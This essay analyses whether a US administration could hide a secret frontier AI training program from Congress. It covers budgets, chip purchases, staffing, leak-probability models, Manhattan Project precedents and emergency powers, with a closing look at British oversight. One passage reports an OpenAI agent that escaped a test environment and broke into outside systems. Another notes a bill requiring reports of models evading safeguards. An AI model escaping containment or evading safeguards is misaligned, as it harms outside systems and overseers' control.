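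Investors more often learn how much money a secret program involves than what it is for. In July 2025, Lockheed Martin told its shareholders that it had lost $950 million on a classified aircraft program, without saying what it was building. An AI company that earned or lost a comparable amount on secret work might also have to disclose it, and a committee could then ask which program it was. But a $640 million training run would be only 1.6 percent of the spending of a company that spends $40 billion a year on computing, small enough to include with other research.

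A rival bidder has exposed at least one secret purchase. Reporters learned of the NSA's cloud contract with Amazon, worth up to $10 billion, from a formal protest that Microsoft filed in July 2021. The Government Accountability Office upheld part of the complaint, and the NSA later chose Amazon again. Losing bidders have a strong motive to complain, but there are none when an agency adds secret work to an existing contract.

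Customers react fastest. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of legislators demanded the legal basis and a legal technology firm sued. The government lifted the controls by the end of the month. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Customers would be slower to complain if the government quietly took a tenth of a company's chips, because they would face longer waits and perhaps higher prices, which they already put up with for ordinary reasons.

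A gap in a company's safety reports could be a sign of a secret model. When leading developers release a model, they usually publish a report on its abilities and risks, and outside groups often test it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish such reports for new models. It also requires them to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in models used only inside the company, and lets them redact published documents to protect national security. A secret model would have no public report or outside evaluation. Legislators could notice that a company had reported no new model for a year while its computing kept growing. That would be a reason to ask questions but weak evidence of a secret model, because companies also delay and abandon models for commercial reasons.

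Accidents could also expose a secret government model connected to the internet, though less predictably. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent that used an unreleased prototype escaped a test environment and broke into several outside systems. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged it five days later, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The public learned about the prototype because an outside company's computers had recorded the damage.

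### The Senate bill on the Pentagon's AI suppliers

Congress has begun to ask these companies for more information. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, S. 5601, on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies that have or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and that either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has.

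These contractors would describe how they vet staff, control access and protect model weights, and would recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would report incidents that pose an acute national security risk within 72 hours, and the secretary of defense would have to tell both armed services committees within seven days. Vincent adds that contractors would have to report past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. That would give the Pentagon, and sometimes the committees, information about results that existing reporting laws do not clearly require.

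The bill is about spies and sabotage more than secret programs. Banks wrote to Hegseth on 7 October about the danger of malicious insiders and asked for a staff briefing, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. The published descriptions include no requirement that the Pentagon tell Congress which models it runs on secret data, what it uses them for or how many chips they occupy. The bill would not cover the CIA's contracts, or a company whose Pentagon work stayed below $100 million unless the company was seeking more.

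The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee, and no vote had been reported by early December. A related amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would direct the secretary to issue voluntary guidance on insider threats within 180 days. S. 5601 will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then, either alone or as part of another bill such as the annual defense authorization.

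## How many people would know

The Senate bill targets insiders who might steal a model for a foreign government. Those insiders could also tell a reporter or a senator that a secret model exists. The likelihood of that depends on how many people a program needs and how much each of them learns.

### Counting the staff

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in July 2026, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organization chart published by The Information. In March it planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, Fortune (2026) reported, citing unnamed Financial Times sources. Anthropic is probably about as large. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives its revenue as $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over 12 months, which implies at least 5,000 people.

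Many employees of AI companies sell products, write contracts or support customers, and a secret program could do without most of those jobs. The teams that build a model are smaller. The Chinese company DeepSeek listed about 200 people in its December 2024 report on its V3 model, including data annotators and business staff. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 had more than 500 authors.

Building a new site takes far more people than running it. Meta expected its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, to employ 5,000 construction workers at the peak and about 500 people permanently. In the autumn of 2025, more than 6,000 people a day were working at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

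These figures allow a rough estimate for two kinds of program. The estimates for officials are the least certain, because agencies do not publish staffing numbers for secret programs.

| Group | Secret run inside an existing company | New program with its own gigawatt site | What they would have to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 200–500 | 1,000–2,000 | Existence; often purpose and results |
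| Data-center operators | 50–100 | 300–500 | That a large job is running |
| Builders, at the peak | None | 5,000–6,000 | Address and size |
| Officials, lawyers, security staff | 100–200 | 500–1,000 | Existence; often purpose |
| Total | 350–800 | 6,800–9,500 | |

Even the larger total is far below the Manhattan Project's workforce of nearly 129,000. Because builders come and go, more people would work at the site than the table shows, but an electrician who wires a server hall learns nothing about the model that runs there.

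Managers can also limit what researchers know about a project. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models from theft, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work at the laboratories does not require direct access to a frontier model's weights. He thought the strictest controls would apply only to small groups. Someone who speeds up training software could contribute to a secret model without knowing which agency wanted it.

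### Clearances and foreign-born researchers

According to AI Frontiers, a standard government background check can take months or years. In late 2024 the Pentagon's vetting agency needed about eight months for a typical Top Secret case, long enough for a frontier model to fall well behind. An agency in a hurry would therefore prefer people who already have clearances. More than a million Americans were eligible for access to Top Secret information in the late 2010s, but few of them had trained a large AI model.

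Only US citizens can normally hold a security clearance, which rules out many AI researchers. An agency may grant a foreigner limited access, but not to Top Secret information. By some measures, according to AI Frontiers, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China. That figure is from the think tank MacroPolo, which looked at researchers with papers at a leading conference in 2022 and classified them by the country where they earned their first degree. Of those working at American institutions, 38 percent came from China and 37 percent from the United States. Some of the Chinese graduates have since become US citizens, but investigators would still ask about their relatives and contacts in China.

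Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 40 percent of them are citizens, and nine in ten of those would pass the security checks. The program would have 360 people to choose from, or fewer if some refused. Taking 300 of them would remove every citizen from some teams, and their foreign colleagues would wonder why.

Clearance investigators may interview an applicant's friends, acquaintances and family. If they spoke to ten people about each of 300 applicants, 3,000 people outside the program would learn that an AI researcher wanted a clearance. Most would think little of it, since the leading AI companies already work openly with the Pentagon.

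Pay is another reason to leave researchers where they are. OpenAI's British subsidiary paid its 110 staff an average of about $3.1 million each in 2025, two-thirds of it in shares, according to Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). Most US civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000 in salary. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

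### When researchers go quiet

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin about it. He could work this out from journals, without a leak, because he knew which scientists would normally have been publishing.

The same method would work less well on AI. Companies such as OpenAI already keep most of their important techniques secret, so a researcher there can publish nothing for two years without attracting attention. A university professor who stopped publishing, withdrew from conferences and took indefinite leave would be more noticeable, especially if a dozen colleagues in the same specialty did so at once.

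Reporters can follow job changes more easily than loans of staff. Palazzolo's chart lists more than 30 powerful people at OpenAI, and reporters covered Meta's 2025 recruiting campaign almost hire by hire. If 20 well-known researchers left for an unnamed employer near Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, the trade press would probably report it within weeks. But if OpenAI lent 200 people, about 4 percent of the company, to a secret project, they would keep their job titles, email addresses and shares, and the organization chart might not change.

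A legislator is unlikely to notice any of this without help. A committee aide could ask an agency how many AI researchers from each employer it had sponsored for clearances that year. That answer would be more useful than a count of missing papers.

### Grimes's model of how long a secret lasts

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that faking the moon landings, for example, would have involved too many people for the hoax to stay hidden. His model assumes that each person who knows the secret has the same small chance, p, of leaking it in any year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it.

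If each of N people has a chance p of revealing the secret in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet that year is (1 − p)^N. The chance that the secret comes out that year is therefore about 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a yearly rate, φ, so the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−tφ), where e is about 2.718.

To estimate p, he worked backwards from three exposed secrets. For the NSA's PRISM program, which collected internet users' data and which Snowden revealed in 2013, he assumed 30,000 people and at least an even chance of exposure within six years. An even chance over six years gives a yearly rate of 0.693 divided by 6, or 0.1155. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^30,000 = 0.1155 gives p = 4.09 × 10^-6, about four in a million, which matches the figure he published.

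The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, gave almost the same result, based on 6,700 people and 25 years. The third case, a scandal over unreliable forensic science at the FBI, gave p = 2.45 × 10^-4, based on 500 people and six years. That is about 60 times as high as the other two. Grimes used the lowest of the three values, which makes a secret look easier to keep.

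| People who know | Exposed in a given year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 5 years, using the FBI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 2.0% | 10% | 18% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 11.5% | 44% | 68% | 99% |

A secret run inside an existing company is close to the first row. At Grimes's preferred value of p, the secret would very probably outlast the model the run produced. A new program with its own site would fall between the two rows, because most of the site's builders wouldn't count as people who know. Counting them all would put it close to the second row.

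Grimes's figures give a conspiracy of 1,000 people only about a 4 percent chance of exposure in ten years, which doesn't support his conclusion that conspiracies of 1,000 or more "quickly become untenable". The conclusion holds for the hundreds of thousands of people he thought a faked moon landing would need, but not for a program the size of a typical AI project.

### Why p is so uncertain

Grimes's three cases were all exposed, so they cannot show how often secrets survive. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes this objection and adds that nobody can count the secrets that remain hidden. If nine programs similar to PRISM had stayed secret, the true p would be about a tenth of Grimes's estimate. Grimes acknowledged that this might bias his result.

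A second error has the opposite effect. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case were the NSA's entire staff, "from director down to janitor" (Robbins 2017, *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*). If only 1,000 of them knew, p would be about 30 times higher, and a 500-person AI program would have a 6 percent chance of exposure each year instead of 0.2 percent. Grimes knew that 30,000 was too many and chose it to keep p low. He argued that p was more likely too low than too high, but no one can check this without a count of the secrets that were never exposed.

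The paper also contained a mathematical mistake. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a comment on the journal's website, a reader using the name nmrqip pointed out that some of Grimes's curves fell over time, as if an exposed secret could become hidden again. The mistake affected only groups that shrink as members die or leave. Grimes accepted the point, and the journal's editor noted that the main results assumed groups of constant size. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids the problem by adding up the risk year by year.

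Hagen's other objections matter more for AI. He cites the philosopher M Dentith, who observed that the people who exposed Grimes's three cases had not taken part in the wrongdoing. Snowden, for example, came across the surveillance programs in his job and collected documents about them. A count of people briefed on a secret training run would miss someone in a similar position, such as an administrator who keeps the company's chips running and notices 130,000 of them assigned to a project with no owner.

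The model also treats everyone as equally likely to talk, though agencies choose and monitor the people they clear. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA required two people to approve certain sensitive actions and watched staff for unusual behavior, according to AI Frontiers. The table is useful for seeing how the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know, but its percentages are not forecasts.

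### AI systems as staff

AI systems now do part of the work of building AI, which could reduce the number of people who have to know about a classified program. According to Anthropic's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, as described in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. The average engineer added more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Claude also runs experiments, prepares training data and automates safety audits.

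These are Anthropic's own figures, from a document meant to sell shares, and writing code is only one part of research. Anthropic also warns in the filing that using AI to build more capable AI could pose a considerable safety risk, particularly if it speeds up progress. Despite the automation, the company's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

A secret program does not need to grow to serve customers, so it could use the same tools to stay small. Suppose AI systems let 100 people do the work of 500. In Grimes's model, the yearly chance of exposure would fall from 0.2 to 0.04 percent with his preferred value of p, or from about 12 to 2 percent with the value from the FBI case. A smaller staff would also leave Congress with fewer witnesses. A committee investigating an accident might find that nobody had read most of the code, and that the few people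 who understood the system were the officials responsible for it.

### Staff who speak out

AI workers have been unusually willing to criticize their employers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public about AI risks. OpenAI had just been criticized for exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they disparaged the company. AI staff published another open letter in July 2026, and in October one of OpenAI's safety leads resigned, calling its culture "broken", Infobae reports.

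This suggests a higher p than at an intelligence agency, at least for people who worked at a company before the secret program arrived. But criticizing a company is much less dangerous than revealing classified information. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who sent one secret report to a news site, was sentenced to more than five years in prison in 2018. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who posted secret documents in an online chat group, was sentenced to 15 years in 2024. The program's managers could also select people who approved of it. If an employee resigned in protest without explaining why, legislators would have someone to contact but would learn nothing about the program from the resignation itself.

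### Does a leak mean that Congress knows?

Grimes assumed that any leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen's strongest reply is that several people revealed parts of the NSA's surveillance before Snowden, with little effect. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress took it up, but not much happened. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, alerted Congress and went to a newspaper reporter after official channels failed. The government prosecuted him. Snowden had documents, which made his account much harder to dismiss.

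A leak about AI could fail in the same way. A newspaper might report that an agency was secretly training a powerful model, and the agency might reply that it uses AI for many purposes. Every member would have heard of the program, but none could tell from the article whether it existed or how large it was. Proof would have to come from documents, such as a chip allocation or a test report. Even leaked documents can go unnoticed. Teixeira had been sharing secrets for more than a year before officials and the press found out.

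Some legislators can know a secret when Congress as a whole does not. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, in an open hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden and the rest of the committee knew about the phone-records program, but he could not say so in public. Most members of Congress learned of it three months later, when the press published Edward Snowden's documents, and Congress responded in 2015 by ending the bulk collection.

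An insider can also go to Congress without going to the press. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the committees received it only after the inspector general told them it existed. An engineer at an AI company who had never been briefed on the secret program might not know that the law applied, or which inspector general to call.

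## War and emergency powers

The Manhattan Project, the Army's effort to build the first atomic bombs, is the most commonly cited example of a huge program hidden from Congress. A president who wanted to hide a frontier AI program would have some of the same advantages. The president could also use emergency laws that Congress has passed since, although most of them require officials to notify legislators.

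### The project's money and electricity

The Manhattan Project received about $2.3 billion and had spent $2.19 billion by the end of 1946, according to figures from General Leslie Groves, who ran it, quoted in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States, 1942-1960* (Pry, 2010). In 2026 prices that is roughly $40 billion, about the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center. The project's plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, drew about 300 megawatts at their peak in 1945. That was roughly 1 percent of the country's electricity and a third of the power that xAI's Colossus 2 data center had for its computers in June 2026. Planners chose Hanford, in Washington State, for the plutonium plants partly because of the power available from the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history.

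When Groves took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942, he expected it to cost under $100 million, much less than the Army's construction program spent in a normal week, according to a passage of his memoir in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025). That December, President Roosevelt approved what became an investment of more than $2 billion. The report that supported his decision itemized only $500 million of it, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

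At first the War Department paid for the atomic bomb with money Congress had already given it. Most came from two accounts, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production", a fund for speeding up the manufacture of war supplies. Both were large and had few instructions attached, so the department didn't need a new budget line for the bomb. By 1944 the project needed more than these accounts could spare. Officials also worried that Germany might be ahead, so they decided to ask Congress for about $800 million.

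### Turning Truman away

Senator Harry Truman of Missouri came close to discovering the secret before then. He led a committee that the Senate had created by unanimous vote in March 1941 to investigate waste and corruption in defense contracts, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office. In June 1943 the committee asked about the land the Army was acquiring near Pasco, Washington, for the Hanford plants. At Groves's request, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it.

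The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* states that Truman did not know the Manhattan Project existed until he became president in April 1945. But he knew a little about it by July 1943, when he wrote to Lewis Schwellenbach, a judge and former senator, that he had heard the project's land was for a plant to make a secret weapon with a terrific explosion. His committee later decided to visit the site, but the War Department refused to allow it.

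### The seven leaders

In February 1944 Stimson briefed three House leaders: Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. He brought General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Vannevar Bush, the government's leading science administrator. In June he briefed four senators: party leaders Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior members of the Army spending subcommittee.

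Pry has Marshall attending the Senate briefing too, but Stimson's diary shows that he could not come, Catie Edmondson of *The New York Times* said in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She also found that one senator had only an hour's notice, by telephone, and an instruction not to tell his staff where he was going. (The historian Barton Bernstein has criticized her newspaper article for presenting the story as a discovery, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not to Do History by the New York Times* (2024). Groves had published the outline in 1962.)

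The House leaders approved the spending without reservation and said the Appropriations Committee needed no further explanation. The War Department would tell Rayburn in advance where its requests would appear in the spending bill. Rayburn, McCormack and Martin would then ask a few members of the committee not to question those items. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody had asked about Expediting Production.

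Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that Marshall had asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and told its members not to ask what it was for. They replied by asking whether a billion would be enough. Tydings may have embellished the story, but it is consistent with how the House leaders behaved.

### How much other members knew

By early 1945, the Manhattan Project was becoming harder to keep secret from Congress. In *Manhattan district*, a memorandum to Secretary of War Stimson, Under Secretary Patterson (1945) described "growing restlessness and impatience" among members about the project's size and cost. They had heard about it from constituents, since about 120,000 people worked at the sites and the Army was struggling to recruit more.

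Two weeks earlier, Robert Patterson had asked a House subcommittee, in closed session, for permission to move more money into Expediting Production. He told its members that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far but refused to answer several other questions, and they raised no objection.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee for Army spending, was harder to satisfy. A year earlier Patterson had talked him out of inspecting the project. Now Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. At a meeting in the office of fellow Republican John Taber, Patterson told Engel that this was the Army's most secret and most important project, and that he himself did not know what it was, although he supervised one of the accounts that paid for it. Taber and a colleague suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and factories.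 Patterson agreed, expecting this to satisfy Engel "for the time being".

Patterson also proposed a tour for two senators and two representatives. Engel and a few colleagues visited Oak Ridge that spring, before the first bomb test in July. Groves later wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money, but Edmondson warns that some of his claims should be treated with caution.

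The Manhattan Project hid its purpose far better than its existence or size. Members of Congress knew that a huge project was under way, and a subcommittee knew roughly what it had cost. Moscow learned much more from its spies. Aftergood (2014) notes that the project prompted more than 1,500 leak investigations. None of those leaks led Congress to debate the bomb before Hiroshima.

### Which conditions still hold

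| Condition | In 1944 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense spending | Up from under $2 billion in fiscal 1940 to $79 billion | Over $1 trillion, growing much more slowly |
| Detail in spending bills | Lump sums | Lump sums in public, with amounts for secret programs in an annex |
| Leaders | Willing to discourage questions, in a war nearly all members supported | Divided by party, with Democrats taking over both chambers in January |
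| Intelligence committees | None | One in each chamber since the 1970s |
| Press | Followed a wartime censorship code | No censorship |

The $800 million was about 1 percent of defense spending in fiscal 1945. One percent now would be about $10 billion, enough to buy the chips for a training run the size of Grok 3's but only a quarter of the price of a gigawatt data center. Budgets in the 1940s also grew so fast that an extra billion dollars looked ordinary. Today a proportionally similar increase would appear in an annex that committee staff read every year.

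In 1944 no law required Secretary of War Henry Stimson to tell any legislator about the Manhattan Project, so he could choose which ones to approach. The most important change since then is that a president must now notify particular committees or leaders under the peacetime reporting laws, which still apply during war.

### Declaring an emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how a president activates well over 100 standby powers in other laws, but it frees no money by itself. The president must declare the emergency, send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily record of official notices. The president must also specify which powers the government will use, either in the proclamation or in a later published order.

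Agencies must keep a file of the significant orders they issue under the emergency, and the president must send copies to Congress, confidentially where appropriate. Every six months, the president also reports the resulting spending to Congress. A secret declaration would activate no powers under the act, but individual orders can be kept secret from the public.

A president can use an existing national emergency for a new purpose. George W. Bush declared one after the September 11 attacks, and his successors kept it in force for more than two decades. Dozens of others are in effect. To get emergency powers for an AI program, a president might need only to publish an order invoking another statute under one of these emergencies, without mentioning computers. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so in practice ending one takes a two-thirds vote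 in each chamber.

### Construction money and the border wall

One of the standby powers, section 2808 of Title 10, covers military construction. In a declared war, or an emergency that requires the use of the armed forces, the secretary of defense may build projects that Congress never authorized if they support those forces. The money must come from construction funds that Congress has already appropriated and the Pentagon has not yet committed. The secretary must notify the defense committees of the decision and the estimated cost. If the building is for one of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, the secretary must also notify the intelligence committees.

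President Trump used this power for his wall on the Mexican border. On 15 February 2019 he signed a bill in which Congress provided $1.375 billion for barriers, far less than the $5.7 billion he wanted, and he declared an emergency the same day. On 3 September Mark Esper, the secretary of defense, notified Congress that he would take $3.6 billion from 127 military construction projects and spend it on 175 miles of barriers. The list of projects, which the Pentagon published the next day, included a middle school at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and repairs to hurricane damage in Puerto Rico.

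In 2019, both chambers of Congress voted twice to end the national emergency that President Trump had declared to fund a border wall. In the March Senate vote, 12 Republicans joined the Democrats. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override either veto. Opponents also sued. President Biden stopped construction of the wall in 2021.

Trump got the money without Congress's consent, but Congress knew how much he had taken, from which bases and for what. Hiding this would have been hard even if he had wanted to, because each delayed project had a base commander expecting a building and usually a member of Congress who had fought for it.

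Since January 2021, Congress has capped the combined cost of projects under an emergency declaration at $500 million, or $100 million if they are all inside the United States. At about $38 million per megawatt, $100 million would buy an AI site of less than 3 megawatts. The cap would not apply in a declared war, but only Congress can declare war.

### Putting government orders first

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can place a "rated" order, which a supplier must accept and, if necessary, deliver before its other customers' orders. The supplier passes the rating down to its own suppliers. The Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year and does not need a declared emergency to do so.

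A rated order would suit a secret program because the rating reveals very little. The order carries a letter code for urgency and another for the type of goods, such as electronic and communications equipment. Nvidia could receive a rated order for 100,000 chips and learn that the Pentagon needed them urgently, but not what they were for.

The Manhattan Project's managers used wartime priorities in the same way. According to the official history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army office that ran the project, they kept its overall priority rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. The rating started at AA-3 in July 1942 and did not reach AA-1 until July 1944, but from September 1942 the office could assign the top rating, AAA, to individual orders that were running late. Because the officials who allocated steel and copper could not know what the project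 was making, the office had to set up a separate liaison staff in Washington to deal with them.

The executive branch does not have to notify Congress of an individual rated order under the Defense Production Act. Legislators receive a yearly report on how agencies use the act, and most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. Another title lets the government lend companies money or promise to buy their products to expand production. For larger commitments, the president must normally notify the House and Senate banking committees and wait 30 days, but can waive this requirement in a declared emergency. Those committees rarely handle the secret parts of the defense budget, so they might learn little from a vague notice.

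The agency still pays for rated chips from its own appropriations, so the purchase should appear wherever those appropriations do. A very large rated order would also cause delays that Nvidia's other customers would notice.

### Contracts outside the usual rules

A 1958 law, at section 1431 of Title 50, lets the president authorize defense agencies to sign or change contracts without following the normal contracting laws. It applies only during a declared war or national emergency, a condition that has been met continuously for decades. An agency could pay a developer in advance, or raise the price of an existing contract without getting anything in return. Agencies have also used the law to promise to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work. An AI company might insist on such a promise before training a model that could cause serious damage.

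The law does not provide money for these payments. For obligations above a threshold, originally $25 million, the agency must notify both armed services committees in writing and wait 60 days of continuous session before going ahead. Either chamber could formerly block a deal by resolution, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision on such vetoes makes that power doubtful. A contract for a Grok 3-sized run would far exceed the threshold. The required wait is longer than under the ordinary rule for a new special access program, so an official who wanted to keep Congress uninformed would do better to use normal classified contracting.

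### Moving money in wartime

Even in wartime, the Pentagon needs permission from Congress to move money between accounts. Congress grants this authority in spending bills, and during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan it added a separate allowance for war accounts, usually a few billion dollars a year. The Pentagon had to notify Congress promptly of each transfer. The Feed and Forage Act, a Civil War-era law, lets the military order food, fuel, transport and medical supplies before Congress has appropriated money for them. The act does not list AI chips, and the secretary of defense must tell Congress immediately after using it.

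A president has more freedom when Congress appropriates war money in a lump sum. Three days after the September 11 attacks, Congress provided $40 billion, and President Bush could use half of it without another appropriation. In *Plan of Attack* (2004), the journalist Bob Woodward reported that in July 2002 Bush approved about $700 million of preparations for invading Iraq, using money appropriated for the war in Afghanistan, while Congress knew almost nothing about it. The Pentagon denied any wrongdoing and said it had spent about $178 million before Congress voted on the Iraq war that October.

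Either figure is of the same order as the cost of a small program to adapt a company's finished AI model. Broad war accounts are probably the closest modern equivalent of Expediting Production. An agency that used one to buy computers could truthfully describe the purchase as support for the war, and the committees would have to ask for details after the money had moved.

### Orders that nobody has published

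Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have drafted presidential emergency action documents, which are orders for a president to sign in a catastrophe such as a nuclear attack. The Justice Department counted 56 of them in the late 2010s. None has become public, but other government records describe some early ones. Those would have allowed officials to detain people considered dangerous, censor the news and suspend the right to challenge detention in court.

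No law requires the president to show these drafts to Congress. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed such a requirement in 2020, but it did not pass. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any draft deals with AI, and there is no evidence that one does. A draft order to take control of private data centers, for example, could exist without any legislator knowing.

A draft order releases no money or equipment until a president signs it, and signing it cannot give the president a power that neither the Constitution nor a statute provides. If a signed order relied on a standby emergency power, the publication and notice rules of the National Emergencies Act would apply. However, after an attack or threatened attack on the continental United States, a separate law lets the president suspend publication in the *Federal Register* if it has become impractical or would not reach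 the public. Even then, the government would have to tell companies what it was ordering them to do, and their customers would notice if it took over the chips.

### Whether leaders would ask

A president might not have to withhold anything if the leaders of Congress preferred not to know. A leader who asks about a secret program shares the blame if it goes wrong and usually cannot claim credit if it succeeds. In 1944 congressional leaders volunteered to keep questions away from the Appropriations Committee. In 1956, when the Senate debated whether to create a joint committee to oversee the CIA, Leverett Saltonstall, a Massachusetts Republican, said that the agency's officials were willing to talk but that senators like him were reluctant to seek information they would rather not have. The Senate rejected the proposal, 59 to 27.

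Pry doubts that this degree of trust could return. He attributes the leaders' silence to unity after Pearl Harbor and respect for Stimson. It helped that Stimson was a Republican in a Democratic administration. Pry suggests that today's partisanship might prevent such silence even under an equally grave threat. People on Capitol Hill also told Edmondson that a member would now rush to the press, either for attention or out of conscience. She was less sure, and told Statecraft that senior members of the national security committees tend to keep things to themselves and that very few people would know the secret.

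Her point is persuasive for the first months of a crisis. After an attack, a president could brief eight leaders about an AI program, and they might well agree to discourage questions. Keeping them quiet for years would be harder. The leaders of 1944 accepted silence about one weapon in a war they expected to end, and the government published an official account of the bomb on 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima. Competition with China over AI has no obvious end. The program would need new chips and money every year, and the leaders asked to approve them may have changed by then.

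Other members would also find it easier to ask about a secret AI program than about the atomic project. Elmer Thomas, who had to approve the bomb's funding, recalled that he had never heard the word "fission" before his briefing. A senator who heard rumors of 100,000 chips at a guarded Army site would know that they were probably for AI, and could ask the secretary of defense which model they were training.

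## Secret AI programs in allied parliamentary countries

British law does not require ministers to notify Parliament before an intelligence agency starts a secret program, and Britain has no equivalent of the Gang of Eight. Only one parliamentary committee regularly sees classified material. A prime minister would therefore have fewer legislators to tell about a secret AI program than a president would. But a program on the same scale would be harder to hide in Britain, because its intelligence budget and electricity supply are much smaller than America's.

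### The nine members who see secrets

The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament. Its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) explains that the prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, the houses appoint them, and they elect their own chair. The ISC oversees MI5 (domestic security), MI6 (foreign intelligence) and GCHQ, which intercepts communications and would be the most likely home for a secret AI program. It also oversees Defence Intelligence and three security units in the Home Office and the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

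Other committees, including the Commons Defence Committee, have no routine access to classified information. A prime minister can brief the opposition leader in confidence, but only custom governs these briefings.

The ISC receives quarterly reports from each body. It sends its own reports to the prime minister before publication, and asterisks mark whatever the government has persuaded it to remove. For example, legislators outside the committee can read in the annual report that MI5 is moving to a cloud platform and that officials approved the outline business case in May 2024, but asterisks replace the amount, which the committee knows.

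### One sum for three agencies

The House of Commons votes money for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ as a single total. In the year to March 2025 they spent £5.21 billion (about $6.8 billion at $1.30 to the pound), 7 percent more than the year before, according to the *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025). Capital spending, which would include buildings and computers, accounted for £1.39 billion.

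The statement leaves out the usual breakdown by budget line. The comptroller and auditor general, the government's chief auditor, checks each agency's full accounts, and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, always an opposition MP, may see them. With the nine members of the ISC, that makes ten of the roughly 1,400 members of the two houses. Other MPs could vote against the total, but the Commons last rejected a spending request in 1919.

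In 2024–25, agencies spent £460 million less than Parliament had voted, close to the price of a training run the size of Grok 3's. About £350 million of the gap was in non-cash items, a category that includes depreciation, so the underspend is not evidence of a hidden reserve.

Money from the intelligence account is easier to see when it is transferred to another department. For example, a Cabinet Office budget memorandum for 2026–27 shows a £13.7 million transfer from the account for a government campus in Manchester. If GCHQ bought chips for itself, there would be no such entry.

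### What ministers can withhold

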